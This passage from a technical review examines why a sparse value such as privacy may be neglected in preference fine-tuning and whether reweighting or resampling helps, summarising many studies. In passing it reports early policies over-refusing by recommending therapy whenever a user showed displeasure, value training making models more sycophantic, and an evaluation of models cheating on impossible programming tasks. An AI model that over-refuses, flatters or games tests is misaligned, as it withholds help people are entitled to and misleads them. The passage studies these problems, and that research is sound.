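The explanations based on the weighted loss and on competing gradients both attribute the neglect of privacy to the 9,500 helpfulness pairs. A simpler explanation is that 500 privacy pairs are too few to teach a model what privacy requires. If so, a specialist trained on only those 500 pairs would also do badly on new privacy prompts, and the joint model's excess loss would be close to zero. Giving the privacy pairs more weight would help little, because it adds no information.

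Chance correlations are stronger in small samples. Suppose a model can detect 1,000 features that have nothing to do with privacy, such as an opening apology or a numbered list, and that the two responses in every pair differ on each of them. In a very large sample, each feature would appear in the better response about half the time. In 500 pairs, the most misleading feature would deviate from 50 percent by about 8 percentage points by chance, compared with less than 2 points in 9,500 pairs. A policy can lower its loss on the small sample by learning such a correlation, which then fails on new prompts.

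The few examples also have to cover many different situations. Home addresses, medical records, leaked passwords and photographs of strangers call for different judgments, and 500 preference pairs spread evenly over 50 such situations leave only ten for each.

### Weights and the effective sample size

Statisticians measure what weighting costs with the effective sample size. For pairs with weights $w_j$, it is

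$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

If the pairs are independent and equally noisy, a weighted average over them is as precise as a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ pairs. Suppose the developer gives each privacy pair a weight of 19, so that the 500 privacy pairs count as much as the 9,500 others. The weights then add up to 19,000 and their squares to 190,000, which gives

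$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{19{,}000^2}{190{,}000} = 1{,}900$$

The pool still holds 10,000 pairs, but its weighted average is as noisy as an average over 1,900. Smaller weights cost much less.

| Weight of each privacy pair | Privacy's share of the total weight | Effective size of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.5% | about 9,590 |
| 5 | 21% | about 6,550 |
| 19 | 50% | 1,900 |

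The privacy pairs all have the same weight, so the formula gives them an effective size of 500 when taken alone, whatever that weight is. Adding helpfulness pairs would not raise the effective size of the whole pool much, because it can never exceed 2,000 when the two values are weighted equally. Weighting is still better than discarding 9,000 helpfulness pairs to balance the pool, which would leave an effective size of 1,000.

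Effective sample size measures only how noisy an average is, so a small one is not in itself a reason to keep the original weights. The unweighted average over 10,000 pairs may be a precise estimate of a compromise the developer does not want.

### Evidence from machine translation

The main multi-task evidence on imbalance comes from *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (Choi, Xin and colleagues, 2023). It reuses Xin and colleagues' earlier task of translating English into French, with 40.9 million training examples, and Romanian, with 0.61 million.

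With a fixed sampling rate, training on both languages has to stop at the same time. The runs lasted up to 450,000 steps with batches of 1,024. If 40 percent of the examples are Romanian, the model sees each Romanian example about 300 times and each French example about seven times. It starts to memorise the Romanian data while it still has French to learn, so stopping before it memorises cuts the French training short. A lower Romanian rate delays the memorisation, but Choi and colleagues found that the model then learns less from each Romanian example it sees.

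Their solution was to train on French alone for 400,000 steps, reset the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, and then train on a mixture of both languages for 50,000 steps. The best mixture for Romanian was half Romanian, so the model saw each Romanian example only about 42 times. Romanian translation was better than with any fixed sampling rate, but French translation was somewhat worse. English-to-Hindi translation, with 0.31 million examples, showed a similar gain, although Hindi is much less like French than Romanian is.

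In control experiments, resetting the optimiser and schedule partway through ordinary mixed training did not produce the gain, and neither did stronger regularisation. When the second stage used Romanian alone, the model lost its ability to translate French and translated Romanian worse than after mixed training. Training in stages did not help when both languages had plenty of data, as French and Chinese did.

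The method also worked in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text in five languages, with almost 17,000 times as much English as Gaelic. Compared with temperature sampling, which draws from small datasets more often than their share, training on English first improved results in every language except Hindi, which had the second most text.

These results support the estimation view in one respect, since hundreds of repetitions could not make up for missing Romanian examples. But the model learned more from the same examples once it could translate into French, so there is no fixed number of examples that a task needs. It is uncertain how far these results apply to preference fine-tuning, because the translation models started from random parameters, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about privacy before it sees its first preference pair. Preference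 training also tends to make few passes through the data, so memorisation is a danger mainly when the developer repeats the sparse pairs. Drawing privacy pairs as often as helpfulness pairs would show the model each privacy pair 19 times for every pass through the helpfulness data.

### Training order in preference models

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later tested this view with reward models. It turned votes on answers at StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, into about 15 million preference pairs, trained reward models on them, and then fine-tuned the models on one of three smaller datasets. The table shows how many percentage points the StackExchange training added to accuracy, averaged over the paper's 18 reward-model tests.

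| Second-stage dataset | Pairs | Gain, 7B model | Gain, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 | +2.6 | +3.3 |
| UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| RLHFlow | about 800,000 | +1.3 | +0.3 |

The first stage helped most when the second dataset was small, as in translation. But the three datasets also differ in content, and the second stage used the smaller dataset alone instead of a mixture. On the four safety tests, which are the closest to privacy, the gains with HelpSteer2 were smaller, at 2.1 points for the 7B model and 0.9 for the 72B model.

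As the models trained on more of the 15 million general preference pairs, they became better at spotting errors and irrelevant answers, but their loss on people's subjective preferences soon levelled off or rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters reward some qualities, such as brevity, that conflict with what the evaluators wanted. If so, a large general dataset cannot replace pairs about a value that it does not express.

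The first stage also contained a sparse pattern, since the shorter answer had won in only a minority of the forum pairs. Early in training, the model correctly predicted 57 percent of these results, compared with 82 percent where the longer answer had won. Accuracy on the longer-answer pairs then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data. No example appeared twice, so the model improved on the rarer pattern as it saw more examples of it, even though their share of the data did not grow. Privacy pairs in which a short refusal beats a detailed answer may be similarly slow to learn.

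### A separate reward for each group

If the helpfulness data is not to blame, training on the privacy pairs separately should not cure the neglect. Research on groups of annotators offers a partial test, with the usual caution that groups are only an analogy for values. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with a proof that one reward model cannot represent groups with different preferences. Pooling the labels averages the groups' preferences by size, so the pooled reward has different parameters, $\phi^*$, from the reward that would suit group $u$, $\phi_u^*$. The distance between them has a lower limit:

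$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the labels, and $D$ is the maximum length of the feature vectors from which the model computes its scores. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they never do. A further theorem, which the paper calls an impossibility result, shows that the policy also earns the group less reward than a policy trained for that group alone would.

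The limit grows only modestly as the group shrinks, since the factor $1-\eta_u$ is 0.5 for a group with half of the labels and 0.95 for a group with 5 percent. More importantly, the proof assumes unlimited data, so ten times as many labels from every group would not change the mismatch. The theorem therefore concerns pooling and does not support the view that sparse values have too few examples to be learned.

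The same is true of the paper's best-known experiment, in which Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences and trained a single reward model on mixtures of their labels.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

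A model that merely lacked information about the minority would guess and be right half of the time. At 10:1, the model was right only 42 percent of the time, which suggests it had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to people who disagreed. Most of the decline also came between 1:1 and 2:1, and at 2:1 the minority still made up a third of the annotators.

The proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, gives each group its own reward model. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, the algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's labels, retrains each model on its annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle. In the experiments, every annotator was in the right group after four rounds. The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

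$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Each round of training finds the group with the lowest average reward, regardless of its size, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of groups, using the language model Tulu2-7B and 50 prompts. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of the original model. For the minority group, policies trained on a single reward at 10 to 1 won 45 to 46 percent of comparisons, while MaxMin-RLHF won 56 to 60 percent. For the majority, MaxMin-RLHF did about as well as the single reward or slightly better. However, the paper describes an even split of annotators for learning the group rewards, so a fairer comparison is with a single reward trained at 1 to 1, which won 52 to 54 percent for the minority group.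 The tests don't show how well the method works when one group supplies few labels.

### When the small group's reward is badly estimated

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) argue in *SharedRep-RLHF* that giving the smallest group equal standing works poorly if the model of what that group wants is wrong. When they repeated an experiment on film reviews from the MaxMin-RLHF paper, the minority's results came near the majority's only once the minority made up about 20 percent of the annotators.

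The explanation is statistical. If a reward is a linear function of known features, an existing bound on the error for group $u$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of labels from that group. With 500 labels, the bound is about 4.4 times as large as with 9,500. The bound also covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the group's own labelled pairs, so a reward learned from requests for addresses might be quite wrong about requests for medical records.

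SharedRep-RLHF reduces what the model has to learn from each group alone. It writes the reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = \big\langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u \big\rangle$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the language model's representation of the prompt and response. The matrix $B$ picks out $K$ traits and is the same for everyone, so all the labels help to estimate it. Only the weights $w_u$, which state how much the group cares about each trait, are specific to the group. When $K$ is 2, the minority's labels have to settle only the balance between two traits. The policy then maximises the reward of the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

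Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of labels. The bound is too optimistic for very small groups because it does not depend on $N_u$, the number of labels from group $u$. Taken literally, it guarantees the same accuracy for a group with one label as for a group with thousands, although one label gives little information about how a group weighs its traits.

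In the film-review experiment, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave positive sentiment a weight of 70 percent and brevity 30 percent. In an experiment on school mathematics, the majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority mostly wanted solutions that proceed through guiding questions. Both groups also gave some weight to correct answers. The table shows the minority's average score. Its last row gives the result for a policy trained on the true scores.

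| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True scores | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The MaxMin results for film reviews are good evidence for the estimation view. Each group had its own reward model on top of a frozen network, so the majority's labels could not distort the minority's reward, and the objective ignored group size. The minority still did worse as its labels became fewer, and a policy using the true scores did much better than all the others. A shortage of examples explains both findings. The bad estimates hurt the majority too, because the policy was optimized for an inaccurate estimate of the minority's preferences. With a minority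 of 1 percent, the majority scored 0.45 under MaxMin-RLHF, 0.69 under SharedRep-RLHF and 0.85 with the true scores.

The mathematics results are less orderly. MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1 percent minority than with 5 or 10 percent. A shortage of labels cannot explain this, so results probably vary between training runs by more than the paper's small margins of error. At 15 and 20 percent, MaxMin-RLHF beat SharedRep-RLHF. One would expect this crossover if the shared traits describe the minority only roughly, because a group with enough labels of its own would then do better without them.

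These experiments also suit the method, because the two groups share a preference in each one. In a longer version of the paper, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) add a test on 10,000 rows of HH-RLHF that is closer to the running example. The majority weighted harmlessness at 70 percent and helpfulness at 30 percent, while the minority cared only about helpfulness. With a 1 percent minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.04 to 0.02, but the majority's fell from −0.12 to −0.33. The minority's win rate against the policy with the true scores rose only from 33 to 34 percent. The minority was not the worse-off group, so an objective that favours the worst-off was unlikely to help it much.

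Sharing traits would help with privacy to the extent that good privacy answers resemble good answers in general, such as by being relevant and clear. Helpfulness pairs about spreadsheets can't teach a reward model which personal details are sensitive, so it must learn that from pretraining or from the 500 pairs.

### How many more pairs a sparse value needs

The obvious remedy is to collect or synthesise more privacy pairs, though the returns may diminish quickly. Aouad and El Gadarri (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the performance of a policy trained on a learned reward grows roughly in proportion to

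$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with an $R^2$ of 97 to 99 percent. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them.

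If $K$ is large, going from 500 to 5,000 comparisons improves performance by only about 17 percent. If $K$ is 6, comparisons beyond about 400 make no difference, although that threshold is approximate because the formula omits constants. A developer who keeps the policy close to the reference model may therefore gain more by letting the policy move further from it than by collecting more pairs. However, the formula describes adding comparisons of the same kind, and new privacy pairs can also cover situations that the first 500 missed.

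The number of pairs needed also depends on the starting model. *VaPR* (2025) trained vision-language models on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 preference pairs. The older LLaVA models improved substantially with the first 3,000 pairs and less with each increase, while the stronger Qwen models improved modestly at first and more with the larger sets. Even several thousand pairs can leave a value poorly learned. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues' specialists, trained on 4,000 pairs each, closed less than half of the gap to full adherence.

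New prompts help more than new responses to old prompts. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets. DPO raised the model's score by 0.28 points on a 100-point scale with 65 pairs from 65 prompts, but did not raise it with 325 pairs from 65 prompts. The effects are tiny and writing sonnets is very different from protecting privacy, but the result is consistent with the concern about coverage. A developer who asks a model for 5,000 variations on the address request may get little more information than the original pairs contained.

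Adding data indiscriminately can even make a reward model slightly worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined almost all the popular open preference datasets and trained a reward model that scored 68.9 on average, while the best single dataset gave 69.4. Correcting existing labels may be a better use of annotators' time. If 145 of the 500 privacy labels (29%) are wrong, the average signal per pair is multiplied by $1 - 2 \times 0.29 = 0.42$. Precision scales with the square of that factor, so the 500 pairs carry at most as much information as about 88 correctly labelled ones.

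The most direct evidence on privacy suggests that a few hundred examples can be enough. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 700 synthetic examples. Their method, also described in the thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), combines explicit reasoning with a reward based on whether a disclosure suits its context. Inappropriate disclosures fell substantially across several model families, and the models performed their tasks about as well as before. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark that tests whether AI assistants leak private information when they act or use tools.

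This result counts against the strongest version of the estimation view, which holds that any model trained on 500 privacy pairs would do badly. The comparison is not exact, though. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers to each prompt and the reward function scores every one, so 700 examples provide far more feedback than 700 preference pairs. The examples were also deliberately varied in their contexts and norms, and 500 pairs collected incidentally may be less varied.

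*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a protocol closer to the running example. It adds varying numbers of synthetic privacy pairs to a DPO pool while keeping the helpfulness and harmlessness data fixed. Such an experiment can show whether extra pairs help, but not why, because they add information and also increase privacy's weight in the loss. In the running example, adding 4,500 privacy pairs would raise their count from 500 to 5,000 and their share from 5 to 34 percent, so either change could explain an improvement.

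## The view that unequal data often does little harm

Joint fine-tuning can neglect a value that has a small share of the data, a weak gradient or too few examples, but unequal data does not always cause neglect. When helpfulness and privacy mostly concern different prompts, one policy can satisfy both, and the proportion of data for each does not change which policy is best. Several experiments suggest that unequal data often does little harm even when more of the prompts involve both values.

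### Larger models and the mix of data

The best-known test comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Bai, Jones and colleagues trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters on sets of 42,000 comparisons. The share of comparisons about harmlessness ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the sets, in steps of 10. The harmlessness comparisons came from red-teaming, in which crowdworkers try to provoke a model into harmful responses.

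Reward models trained on one value alone did far worse than chance on the other, so the two values conflict. When the training data mixed the two, small models' average accuracy across both values rose gradually to a peak near an even mix and then fell. Large models' average accuracy rose steeply once the data included a little of each value, and it stayed nearly flat across the middle range of mixes.

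Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model first identifies the type of request and then scores the response accordingly, and that large models are better at the first step. Similarly, in the two-parameter model of detail and discretion, the shares of data matter less when the model is better at identifying personal data.

That first step may need few examples. In a separate test, the researchers used the models' internal activations to pick out harmful requests as departures from ordinary ones. Without any harmful examples, their best detector ranked a random harmful request above a random ordinary one about 85 percent of the time. With ten examples, the figure was 94 percent for the largest model and 86 percent for the smallest. So 500 pairs should be plenty for learning to recognise a privacy request, though knowing how to answer one is harder.

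The researchers also trained on all their data and multiplied the harmlessness loss by up to 10. A weight of 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest model and by only 1.5 percent in the largest. Even so, average accuracy was higher with a weight of 2 or 3 than with the default of 1. Because the data had more comparisons for helpfulness, the default gave helpfulness more influence on training than was best for average accuracy.

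These results are weaker evidence about a 95 to 5 split than they seem. The smallest share above zero was 10 percent, or 4,200 comparisons, which is more than eight times the number of privacy pairs in the running example. A 5 percent share falls between the measured points at zero and 10 percent, where the large models' curve is steep. The experiment also tested only reward models, not the policies trained on their scores.

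The value with fewer preference pairs does not always suffer when policies are trained. Bai and colleagues had fewer pairs for harmlessness than for helpfulness, yet many of their policies early in the project overdid harmlessness, for instance by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to refusals, which can score well on red-teaming prompts and are easier to learn than helpfulness. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

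Newer tests of capacity are small in scale. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* added up to 1,076 privacy pairs to 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 harmlessness pairs, which cut each original value's share of the data from 50 percent to as low as 24 percent. Every model trained for 100 updates, so models given more privacy pairs were trained on the original pairs less often. The table shows how often the trained models gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one, after adjusting for length.

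| Privacy pairs added | Helpfulness, 270M model | Harmlessness, 270M model | Helpfulness, 2B model | Harmlessness, 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9% | 46.1% | 61.1% | 44.4% |
| 269 | 58.0% | 44.1% | 61.6% | 43.1% |
| 538 | 58.0% | 43.6% | 60.9% | 43.1% |
| 1,076 | 58.8% | 42.7% | 59.8% | 48.9% |

Helpfulness hardly changed in either model when its share of the data was halved. Harmlessness declined steadily in the smaller model but not in the larger one, as the capacity argument predicts. This supports the argument only weakly, because the drop of 3.4 points amounts to about five of the 150 test pairs, the two models belong to different generations of Google's Gemma family, and the larger model's last harmlessness score varied widely between runs. Neither model reached 50 percent on harmlessness under any mixture, so the models had learned little about harmlessness that the privacy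 pairs could disrupt.

The training method may matter as much as the size of the model. In on-policy self-distillation, a model generates the responses it learns from and also acts as its own teacher. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) varied the amount of safety data and the ratio of benign to harmful prompts, and found that neither had much effect on how well this method worked. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it may not be as robust.

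### Transfer from other values

A value with few pairs may also benefit from pairs about other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured this transfer by testing their specialists for 49 values on all 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The specialists started from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The test had 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions, and a language model judged how closely each response followed the value in question.

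Let $a$ be the model's adherence to value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ its adherence afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The transfer score is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A score of 0.5 means training closed half the remaining gap to full adherence, and a score of −0.5 means it removed half the existing adherence.

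For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score on the target value averaged 0.33. Scores on other values averaged 0.18 in magnitude, and the lowest was −0.79. Training on a value changed adherence to that value by an average of 17 percentage points and adherence to another value by 10, so side effects were more than half as large as the intended effect.

The side effects were also similar across the eight combinations of base model and training method, with an average rank correlation of 0.76 between their patterns of transfer. For the two smaller models trained with DPO, the correlation was 0.89. Whether a sparse value gains or loses therefore seems to depend more on the values involved than on the model.

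Ignoring the sign hides whether transfer helps on balance. This test could also hardly show a general benefit, because every scenario sets two values against each other, and a response that follows one more closely usually follows the other less. The test can show which values rise and fall together, but not whether training on a large pool would raise them all.

To see which values belong together, Liu and colleagues sorted 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups, using the internal activations of a language model:

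- *attunement*, which covers healthy relationships and users' emotional growth
- *rigour*, which covers careful reasoning and good work on a task
- *stewardship*, which covers the welfare of society and of third parties
- *integrity*, which covers professional norms and intellectual honesty

This grouping matched the measured transfer better than two existing taxonomies. A sparse value should therefore gain when the common values are in its own group. For example, pairs about spreadsheet formulas would probably help a rare value such as checking one's sources. Privacy is not among the 66 values, but it probably belongs under stewardship because it resembles consideration for third parties, which is on the list. The spreadsheet pairs could help privacy less, and any pairs that reward giving users whatever they ask for could harm it.

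Similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted transfer, as its rank correlation with the measured scores was only 0.05. Persona vectors predicted transfer much better, with a correlation of 0.45. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations on responses that support a value and on responses that oppose it. A correlation of 0.45 can help a developer decide which values to check first, but it is too low to replace checking them.

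Related values may also make each other more robust. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on sets of six values, with 2,000 pairs for each, and then added a reply to the conversation that violated one of the values. Models trained on values with similar persona vectors were more likely to return to the intended behaviour (a correlation of 0.43).

Training a model on almost any other value may make it less honest. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on subsets of preference data that each expressed one value. The training also strengthened related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Positive values made the models safer, but every value made them more validating and sycophantic. A developer with few preference pairs about honesty therefore cannot count on the rest of the data to teach a model to tell users unwelcome things.

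*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. The experiment replaced 5 percent of OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data (the same share as in the running example) with conversations that rewarded the model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computation on standard data alone. On held-out conversations of the new kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The model trained on the mixed data also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations and significantly worse on only three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

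In a stricter test, the 5 percent came entirely from conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When all health and science conversations were left out instead, the model still improved on health evaluations.

A value with a 5 percent share can therefore have a large effect on the finished model, but the conditions here were favourable. Standard reinforcement learning data probably rarely rewards the opposite of truthfulness or fairness. Each conversation also had its own grading criteria, which give fuller guidance than a preference pair. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a 5 percent share only with no share, so the traits might have improved more with 20 or 50 percent.

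### One model for several preferences

If pooling itself caused neglect, a jointly trained model should do worse than a specialist. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two on opposed preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them. Using about 1,000 training examples, they trained models with DPO on one side of each opposition or on both. Each prompt describes a dilemma, states which preference to follow and offers up to five options. The table shows how often the models picked an option that fit the stated preference.

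| Model | First side, trained alone | First side, trained jointly | Second side, trained alone | Second side, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.4% | 77.8% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 88.5% | 79.5% | 85.5% |

The joint model did better in four of the six comparisons, and its worst loss was 5.7 points. Llama's results are less reliable, because each of its one-sided models did better on the side it wasn't trained on. But pooling also did little harm with the two Qwen models, and a single model replaced two.

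Wang and colleagues then compared training on 1,000 examples about one kind of choice with training on a mixture of four kinds: risk, competition, patience and reliance on intuition. The narrow model was the most accurate on its own kind of choice but did not generalise to the others. The mixed models were slightly less accurate on each kind, but their accuracy varied much less between kinds. The paper gives the size of the mixtures as 1,000 or 4,000 examples per kind, but its dataset has only 4,652 dilemmas, too few for 4,000 of each kind. If these figures are totals, the smaller mixture held only about 250 examples per kind.

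The researchers also varied how much each side counted in the loss for their own method, which trains on both sides of a dilemma in the same update. The model did badly on a side with no weight, but even a small weight brought a large improvement. Like the steep edges of the curves for large reward models, this suggests that most of the improvement comes from the first small amount of weight. On the harder version of the test, however, in which the model has to select every fitting option, equal weights worked best.

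But these prompts state which preference applies, so they remove the main difficulty, which is inferring it. A user who asks for a former colleague's address does not add that privacy should come first. When the model has to infer the priority, even pooling balanced data can do harm, as it did to the reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on both halves of HH-RLHF.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

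A developer might also worry that 9,500 helpfulness pairs will erase what the policy has learned about privacy. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested a sequential version of this, with helpfulness training after safety training, on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks for models that use simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a user with a full disk asks the model to delete as many files as possible, and the model has to recognize that some of them matter. Two other language models scored the results for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

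Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO first on safety and then on helpfulness. The measure of persistence compares the result with models trained on only one of the two:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then help}} - S_{\text{help only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{help only}}}$$

Each $S$ is the safety score after the training named in the subscript. A persistence of 1 means the helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0 means it completely undid the safety training. Persistence averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 across models. In the opposite order, safety training undid almost all of the helpfulness training, with average persistence of 0.11 and 0.04 at the two settings of $\beta$.

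DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model may explain why the second stage changed the models less, since its reference was the safety-trained model. Plaut replies that the first stage had the same kind of penalty and still changed the models far more. A simpler explanation may be that DPO had much more room to improve safety than helpfulness. Before any of this training, the four models scored between 2.2 and 2.7 on helpfulness but only between 1.4 and 1.7 on safety. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled it out.

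The policy that persisted also failed to satisfy both values. Across all the training sequences, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77 percent of the variation. Training on both values at once produced another point on the same line, even though the data contained good examples of both, such as looking up the relevant facts and then offering the user clear options. The joint dataset was much smaller than the others, which may explain part of the failure. For the running example, the result offers some hope that privacy would survive later helpfulness training, but less hope that the policy would produce answers that serve both values.

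Chat models have usually been more fragile. As Plaut notes, earlier studies found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a chat model's refusals. A few good examples may limit that damage. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on school mathematics. A small number from the Aegis dataset sharply reduced the success rate of harmful requests, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With examples from the BeaverTails dataset, safety got worse as their share grew. *DataRx* attributes the Aegis result to narrow coverage and the BeaverTails result to noisy examples. If that is right, a developer who only adds more privacy data could make the policy less careful.

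The order of training mattered less in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which used a method that rewrites prompts to call for both values. Training on harmlessness first gave an average score of 86.3 percent, training on helpfulness first gave 82.1 percent, and both beat ordinary DPO. The rewritten prompts may leave less conflict between the values for the second stage of training to bring back.

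### Whether common values deserve more weight

Even if unequal data shifts a policy towards helpfulness, one could argue that the shift is desirable. Helpfulness matters in nearly every conversation and privacy in few, so a small improvement in helpfulness may benefit more people than a large improvement in privacy. On this argument, a value's share of the preference pairs is a reasonable estimate of how much it matters.

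Suppose that value $i$ is at stake in a fraction $f_i$ of conversations, that the policy fails it in a fraction $e_i$ of those, and that each failure costs $s_i$. The expected cost per conversation is

$$\sum_i f_i\, s_i\, e_i$$

A developer who wants to minimise this harm should weight each value by $f_i s_i$, its frequency times its stakes. The 95 to 5 split is right if privacy is at stake one-nineteenth as often as helpfulness and failures of either kind do equal harm. But if privacy is at stake in 1 percent of conversations and helpfulness in the other 99, and a privacy failure does 50 times as much harm, privacy should get about 34 percent of the weight. A large difference in stakes is easy to imagine, since a leaked home address can endanger someone who never took part in the conversation.

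Example counts are also a poor measure of frequency in ordinary use, because they depend on what developers can afford to collect and what annotators are willing to do. Bai and colleagues warned their crowdworkers that red-teaming could be upsetting and often invited them to switch to helpfulness tasks. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* notes that existing red-teaming sets hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while benign instruction data is orders of magnitude larger. Counts can also overstate frequency. The 42,000 red-teaming comparisons in the Anthropic study are probably a far larger share of its data than attempts to provoke harm are of ordinary use.

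Frequency matters even less in a conflict within a single conversation. Whether the policy should reveal the colleague's address depends on what the user and the colleague stand to gain or lose, not on how many other people ask about spreadsheets. Frequency is a better guide when a model cannot learn everything well and the developer has to choose which failures to accept. This is most likely with small models, where the mix of data also has the largest effect.

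## Whether reweighting and resampling restore neglected values

If a developer decides that a 5 percent share gives privacy too little influence, the easiest corrections are reweighting, which changes how much each pair counts in the loss, and resampling, which changes how often training draws each pair. Both reuse the existing 10,000 pairs. They can correct an unintended weighting or strengthen a privacy gradient that is too weak relative to the gradients from other values, but they can't add information that the 500 privacy pairs lack.

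### Inverse-frequency weights, temperature sampling and group DRO

Inverse-frequency weighting divides each pair's contribution to the loss by $n_i$, the number of pairs for its value. Every value then has the same total weight, and each privacy pair in the running example counts 19 times as much as a helpfulness pair.

Temperature sampling allows settings in between. Training draws the next pair from value $i$ with probability

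$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the shares stay as they are, and as $T$ grows they approach equality. The table shows what happens over 10,000 draws, the equivalent of one pass through the pool.

| Temperature | Privacy's share of draws | Draws per privacy pair | Draws per helpfulness pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 3.7 | 0.86 |
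| 5 | 36% | 7.1 | 0.68 |
| Equal sampling | 50% | 10 | 0.53 |

Under equal sampling, training repeats each privacy pair ten times and leaves out at least 4,500 of the helpfulness pairs.

Giving a pair 19 times the weight has the same average effect on an update as drawing it 19 times as often, but it makes the updates more uneven. In an ordinary pass with batches of 16, many batches contain no privacy pair, and the few privacy pairs in the others count heavily. Drawing privacy pairs as often as other pairs puts about eight in each batch. Both methods reduce the effective sample size.

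Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, does not fix the shares in advance. It minimises the average loss of whichever value currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_i L_i(\theta)$$

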